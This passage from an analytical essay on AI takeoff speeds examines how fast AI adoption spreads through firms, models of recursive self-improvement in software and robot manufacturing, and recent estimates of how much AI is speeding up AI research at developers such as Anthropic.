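| Measure of use | Latest level | Years from survey to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in four countries (executives' survey) | 69% | 2.8 |
| US employees, at least a few times a year | 53% | 4.1 |
| US firms with 250 or more staff | 41% | 5.1 |
| All US firms (Census) | 25% | 6.6 |
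| US employees, daily | 16% | 7.7 |
| Executives' hours, out of a 40-hour week | 4% | 10.8 |

The shared pace is an assumption, and heavy use may well spread more slowly than occasional use. The dates differ by eight years even with the same curve shape. The bottom row is the closest to what impact takeoff measures, but it still overstates replacement, because an executive who spends an hour using AI is still working during that hour.

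The Census pace also gives a rough estimate of the missing elasticity, $s$. If prices fall 13-fold a year and $k$ is 0.50, $s$ is about 1.2. If $s$ is instead 2, the real cost of getting work done with AI is falling by about 40% a year, not 92%. Neither figure is a proper measurement, because the formula describes shares of spending and the Census pace is based on counts of firms. But adoption is clearly much slower than the falling price of a benchmark score would suggest.

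### Faster than most earlier technologies

8.7 years is quick by historical standards. It is close to the fastest case on Fisher and Pry's list and to Davidson's guess of about ten years for deployment. Arnulf Grübler collected 265 cases of diffusion in the United States. Their average takeover time was about 41 years, and the most common range was 15 to 30 years.

This comparison makes AI's uptake look faster than it is relative to earlier technologies. Most of the historical figures measure how far a technology had displaced its rival, such as the tonnage of steel made by a new process, while the Census measures how many firms have used AI at all. Fisher and Pry would probably have found shorter takeover times if they had counted steelmakers that owned at least one furnace of the new type.

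*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated the adoption lag, which is the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. AI has mostly skipped this delay, because anyone with an internet connection can use a new model soon after its release, but early access doesn't guarantee intensive use. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively those countries used new technologies had widened.

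### The argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan (no connection with the price model) and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case that slow diffusion will hold AI back. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes advances in AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. New methods may appear every few months, but an organisation has to change its routines, its staff's skills and often its legal arrangements before it benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

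Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. That required new buildings, and managers and workers who knew how to use them.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests, but when researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed about two-thirds of cases. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly, however capable the underlying model is. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse access with use. Many Americans had tried generative AI by 2024, but it accounted for at most a few per cent of working hours.

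The data since then fit this account fairly well. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok cites a similar result from the Census: 95.7% of businesses in the winter of 2025–26 said AI had not changed their total employment, compared with 94.6% two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, but only enough to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%.

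These surveys cover the early part of the curve, where almost any theory predicts small effects, and most of them predate the models of late 2026. They are therefore better evidence that AI's impact has been slow so far than that it will stay slow.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI model can do some of the work of fitting itself into a business, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The model can write the software that connects it to old databases, convert records and draft instructions for staff. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected early models to need a lot of tedious integration, and later ones to join a company much as a remote employee does, with a login and a list of tasks. Adoption could then jump because firms would no longer have to do the difficult integration work.

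This helps more when less human work remains. In the earlier example, people accounted for 80% of the cost of a job, and free AI raised its market share from 10% to only 12%. If AI also took over half of the human part, its share would reach 22%. If people were left with only 5% of the original cost, it would reach 69%. So most of the effect comes near the end, when AI can do nearly all of the integration and checking. The last part that still needs people may be legal responsibility or a regulator's approval, which a more capable model can't supply by itself.

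Firms that never reorganise could still lose their markets to new firms built around AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use in younger firms, as one would expect if this were starting to happen, but young firms tend to adopt any new technology sooner.

The log-odds of adoption in the Census survey rose by about 0.5 a year under both wordings, whereas the pace should have increased if AI were already speeding up its own adoption. But a count of firms misses any firm's move from occasional to constant use, and there are signs that this kind of use is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity isn't the same as use, but suppliers would be unlikely to keep adding it without demand.

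### Developers don't have to wait

Slow diffusion is a much weaker limit on capability takeoff. The few companies that build the most capable models can use them in their own research without waiting for hospitals, banks or the average small business to adopt them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. By comparison, the odds that a US business uses AI double about every 16 months at the Census pace.

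Narayanan and Kapoor think developers need experience from real use to make AI reliable, as makers of self-driving cars did, so slow adoption would also slow the technology. This argument is convincing for work such as medicine or management, where the only good test is to try something and see what happens. It is less convincing for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the result and a developer can generate as many new problems as it can afford to run. AI research falls between the two, since an experiment gives a clear result but takes time and computing power.

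## When AI does the research: experience curves with feedback

At steady output, progress along an experience curve slows down, because each doubling of cumulative production needs as many units as everything produced before it. This no longer holds if the product speeds up the gathering of experience. AI that does AI research would do so, because each improvement would let the same computers do more research. Ordinary products such as solar panels can't design their successors, but they have some feedback too, because more of them sell as they get cheaper.

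### Software research on fixed hardware

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let $X$ be cumulative research effort. Set both to 1 at the start. The experience curve is then

$$A = X^b$$

which is the usual cost curve turned upside down, because the cost of AI work is $1/A$. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling $A$ doubles the research done each day, so

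$$\frac{dX}{dt} = kA = kX^b$$

For $b = 1$ the solution is the exponential $X = e^{kt}$. For any other $b$ it is

$$X = \bigl[1 + (1-b)\,kt\bigr]^{1/(1-b)}$$

If $b$ is 0.8, this is $(1 + 0.2kt)^5$, which grows forever but more slowly than an exponential. If $b$ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at $t = 1/[(b-1)k]$ and $X$ becomes infinite. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so some limit missing from the equation has to slow the growth before then.

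Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{(1-b)/b}$ times as long as the one before, which is 19% longer for $b = 0.8$ and 11% shorter for $b = 1.2$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| $b$ | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

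With $b = 1.2$, all the later doublings, however many there are, would fit into the 17 months after the thousandfold gain.

A value of $b$ below 1 rules out runaway growth but sets no useful minimum on the length of a takeoff. Suppose $b$ is 0.8 and research speeds up tenfold when AI takes it over. As efficiency $A$ rises, its growth rate then falls in proportion to $A^{-0.25}$ and returns to its old level only after a 10,000-fold rise. If efficiency had previously been doubling every nine months, that rise would take a little under four years, compared with about ten at the old pace.

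### Which side of one?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same threshold as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With no extra people or chips, growth accelerates if a 1% rise in $A$ raises the rate of improvement, $dA/dt$, by more than 1%. If the increase is smaller than 1%, the growth rate falls toward zero.

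Differentiating the experience curve shows how the two versions fit together:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = b\,A^{1-1/b}\,\frac{dX}{dt}$$

When people supply a steady amount of research, the elasticity is $1 - 1/b$, which is below 1 for every positive $b$. When AI supplies research in proportion to $A$, the elasticity rises by 1, to $2 - 1/b$. That gives 0.75 for $b = 0.8$ and 1.17 for $b = 1.2$.

Two 2025 studies for the research group Forethought, one by Eth and Davidson and the other by Davidson and Houlden, examined these returns to software research. Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on how quickly AI had become more efficient at reaching the same performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's historical evidence implies that software progress would not accelerate without an additional feedback loop. This offers limited reassurance, because the experience curve gives the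 same result for any $b$, and acceleration depends on whether the returns are high enough once AI does the research.

The estimate of $b$ is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of research effort. The training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a growth rate of 0.94 a year. If cumulative research effort grew at a rate of 0.8 a year over the same period, $b$ would be about 1.2. If it grew at 1.2 a year, $b$ would be about 0.8. Outsiders don't know the true figure, and Cunningham and colleagues list companies' spending on each research input among the biggest gaps in the data. The calculation also uses the same $m/g$ ratio as the industrial records, so it would produce a plausible $b$ even if efficiency had improved for reasons unrelated to research effort.

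Cunningham and colleagues tried a more direct calibration, using Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reported gains suggest the figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The shortfall is substantial, because over ten points 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold gain. But they call the calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

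### Calendar time or cumulative investment

All this assumes that effort drives progress. If efficiency followed a time trend instead, adding AI researchers would not speed it up. Forecasters have argued over which rule fits computer chips, the field where both have their longest record.

One participant in an online exchange plotted the progress of chips up to 2010 in several ways. Annual revenue and investment predicted it poorly, cumulative investment did notably better, and calendar time did slightly better still. He concluded that extending a straight line over time gives a good forecast until AI speeds up research enormously. Another forecaster objected that if a huge change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should alter it somewhat. The first participant replied that some steps in developing a technology must happen in sequence, and that forces pushing the trend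 up and down usually cancel out unless one becomes very large.

It's unclear from the plots which of the two rules is right, because investment in chips grew fairly steadily before 2010, and the rules look alike when growth is steady. After 2010, cumulative investment would probably have been the better guide, but perhaps only because investors spent less once progress had slowed. The point that some experiments must be run in sequence is more useful. A million AI researchers working in parallel can't run an experiment that depends on the result of one still in progress, so the speed-up may be much smaller than their number suggests.

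### Robots that build robots

Software research bears on capability takeoff. A similar loop in manufacturing would bear on impact takeoff, and it needs much weaker conditions to accelerate.

Let $X$ now be the number of robots built, and suppose that none wear out. Their output is proportional to $X$, a fixed share of it goes into building more robots, and the cost of each robot falls as $X^{-b}$. Then

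$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \frac{sX}{X^{-b}} = sX^{1+b}$$

Here $s$ is a constant. Even without learning ($b = 0$), robots that build robots multiply exponentially. Learning ($b > 0$) shortens each doubling. In the software loop, learning is the only source of growth.

Each doubling of the robot population takes $2^{-b}$ times as long as the last, where $2^{-b}$ is 1 minus the learning rate. With a learning rate of 29%, or $b = 0.5$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If the first doubling of robots took a year and $b$ were 0.5, the second would take eight and a half months and the third six months. Under the equation, the robot population would become infinite after 3.4 years.

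*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on this loop, uses historical experience curves to judge how strong the effect would be. For machinery, production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost, which corresponds to learning rates of 50% to 24%. For computer chips, it takes only 0.2 doublings, a learning rate of 97%. Overall, the essay estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, which corresponds to a $b$ between 0.2 and 1 in the equation.

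The figure for chips is far above the 44% that Lafond and colleagues found for transistors. The unit of production may explain the difference. The number of transistors made has grown much faster than the number of chips, so counting chips spreads the same progress over fewer doublings. The estimates for machinery also attribute the whole fall in cost to experience. If experience accounts for only half of it, as the wartime records suggest, a $b$ of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and each doubling takes 84% as long as the last.

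A reader of the essay suggested that superintelligent engineers would have a steeper curve because they would learn more from each robot. One of the essay's authors replied that learning ten times as much per unit is equivalent to having made ten times as many units. With $b = 0.5$, that cuts cost once, to 32% of its previous level, without changing the curve's slope. The reader then argued that less capable designers might stop improving a product at a level that better ones would pass, and the gap in what they learned per robot would keep widening.

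The author accepted that experience curves probably flatten near the limits of a given technology, and that research is then needed to reach the next S-curve. A curve that includes such research should flatten only near the ultimate limits of the technology, or of its designers' ability. This is plausible, but it means that the slope of an ordinary manufacturing curve can't describe the whole process, so the research has to be forecast too.

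With a cost floor, growth would continue but stop accelerating. Suppose materials and energy prevent the cost of a robot from falling below a quarter of its starting level. With $b = 0.5$ and a first doubling of one year, the cost would reach that floor after the number of robots had doubled four times, which would take about two and a half years. After that, the number of robots would double every three and a half months for as long as materials, energy and sites lasted.

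### Takeoff models built on the loop

Davidson's takeoff estimates come from a growth model with this kind of feedback. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. He then calculated how quickly developers would cross that gap:

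| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment, as a simple average | 8 years |
| Human investment, with more of the bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automation of research and the economy as well | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about the size of the gap as well | 4 years |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

Adding feedback from automation changes the takeoff length more than any other step, cutting it from 12 years to 5. The simulation gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years. Davidson lowered the 0.8-year figure by eye to 0.3 years, or about three months, partly to allow for jumps that the model couldn't represent.

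The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released around the start of 2026, has the same core but separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best people's research taste. After that, the outcome depends on how fast AI's taste improves compared with how fast good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Depending on the inputs, the simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

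Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, initially estimated a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three years. With his inputs, the model gave 26% and 43%. He adjusted these figures upwards partly because the model omits AI's effects on chip research and production.

The early part of the forecast relied on METR's time horizons, which made it unstable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly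 because he had lowered the horizon it required, at 80% success, from three years to one. He lowered it because a new AI model had impressed him, so one of the AI Futures Model's most important inputs still depends on judgement.

In August the developers added company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, as other ways to estimate when coding will be fully automated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer uplift. They assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady pace. An uplift of 1.5 has an excess of 0.5, which four doublings would raise to 8, for an uplift of 9. Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what they are forecasting, but the method is very sensitive to its starting point. If the true uplift were 1.1 instead of 1.5, reaching the same level would take more than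 two extra doublings.

### Halfway after fifteen months

A logistic substitution that takes 18 months to go from 10% to 90% spends nine of them on each side of the halfway mark, slowing down throughout the second nine. Feedback produces the opposite pattern, as a model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows. Gan uses an index of capability, $F$, that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

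$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta\,e^{\rho F}\sqrt{xK}$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant, $K$ is the developer's computing power and $x$ is the share of that power used for research that makes models more capable. Gan sets $\rho$ so that research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones. Computing power doubles every six months, but because of the square root, research capacity doubles only once a year. The takeoff lasts 18 months and is halfway complete after about 15, so the second half takes only about three. A forecaster who mistook the first 15 months for the first half of an S-curve would expect the second half to take at least another year.

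Most of this lopsidedness comes from AI's help with research. If AI helped but computing power stayed fixed, and the takeoff still lasted 18 months, the halfway mark would come after 13.7 months. It would come after 11.2 months if computing power grew but AI didn't help.

The 18 months is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The tenfold gain in productivity is also an assumption. The calibration is therefore not evidence that takeoff will be this fast. It does show that the warning time left at the halfway mark can be a small fraction of the time already elapsed, which no logistic curve allows.

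### What could slow the loop

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,E^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $E$ is the computing power available for research. If $E$ stays fixed, doubling the amount of AI labour raises progress by only 46%. Putting this into the software loop gives $dX/dt = kX^{0.55b}$, so growth runs away only if $b$ is above 1.8. A $b$ of 1.2, which ran away in the simple version, would now fizzle out. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, because more efficient software also makes many experiments cheaper.

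The formula still lets unlimited labour produce unlimited progress. The AI Futures Model treats labour and computing power as slight complements, which means that a shortage of one can't be fully made up with the other. A standard way to write this is

$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{r} + \tfrac12 E^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

with $r$ below zero. However large $L$ becomes, $R$ can't exceed $2^{-1/r}E$. If labour and computing power start out equal, the model's central value of −0.15 for $r$ puts the maximum speed-up at about 100-fold. With $r = -1$ it would be twofold. Nobody has measured $r$ well enough to choose between a brake that hardly matters and one that nearly prevents takeoff on fixed hardware.

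Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much research speeds up. If AI does a fraction $f$ of research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. Automating half the tasks doubles its speed, 90% gives a factor of 10 and 99% a factor of 100. Automating the last few per cent therefore speeds up research more than automating all the rest. Those last tasks may well require judgement, as designing evaluations does. METR asked AI to design some and found them useless. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

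Kwa's simpler model puts these brakes together with diminishing returns. It has eight parameters, and in it AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it. Once $f$ is close to 1, with chips and staff held constant, the growth rate of software efficiency $S$ is proportional to

$$S^{\alpha v - \beta}$$

In this expression, $\alpha$ measures the returns to labour, $v$ measures how quickly better AI automates more tasks, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In Kwa's ranges, $\alpha v$ is at most 0.23 and $\beta$ is at least 0.3, so the exponent is always negative and the loop can't accelerate by itself.

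Yet the median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have increased software efficiency by a factor of between a thousand and ten million, because the supply of chips keeps growing and automation adds to it. METR cautions that the parameters are educated guesses and that Kwa couldn't test the model on earlier data, since AI did so little research before 2025. But his result shows that several constraints together can prevent runaway growth without making progress slow.

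Chips and data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI improves mainly at the narrow skill of optimising AI benchmarks, research could accelerate while broader abilities lag behind. That acceleration would be weak evidence of takeoff by Davidson's measure, which covers all cognitive work.

### How much faster is AI research already?

In the earliest careful measurement, a METR experiment that ran from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, whereas a feedback loop requires AI to speed up the work. METR began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the people who would have shown the largest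 gains were probably missing. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Later evidence points to a sizeable gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Research sped up by less than that, because people write more low-value code when coding takes less effort. In an entry listed in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase in code still implies that coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

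METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of refusals by giving every participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can measure. Also, if progress on the script flattened out towards the end of the day, a modest difference in quality would have produced a large difference in time.

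The broadest measurement covers a whole company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

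Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Tadepalli argues that the computing power used for research explains much of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Greenblatt's exponents suggest why. If labour and research computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The distinction matters for the feedback loop because software can copy itself at no cost but chips have to be manufactured, so a speed-up that depends on buying more chips can't continue on fixed hardware.

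Even a speed-up caused entirely by AI wouldn't show whether returns are above or below 1, because research gets faster while AI is taking over from people whether $b$ is 0.8 or 1.2. The two cases can be told apart only later, when AI does most of the work and each doubling of efficiency starts to take either more or less time than the last. That point has not come. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and found that AI at Anthropic was not yet making highly significant unaided contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers there described early signs that it soon might, and Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

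The AI Futures Project responded to METR's estimate within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all of them expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The main new input was METR's estimate of the speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.
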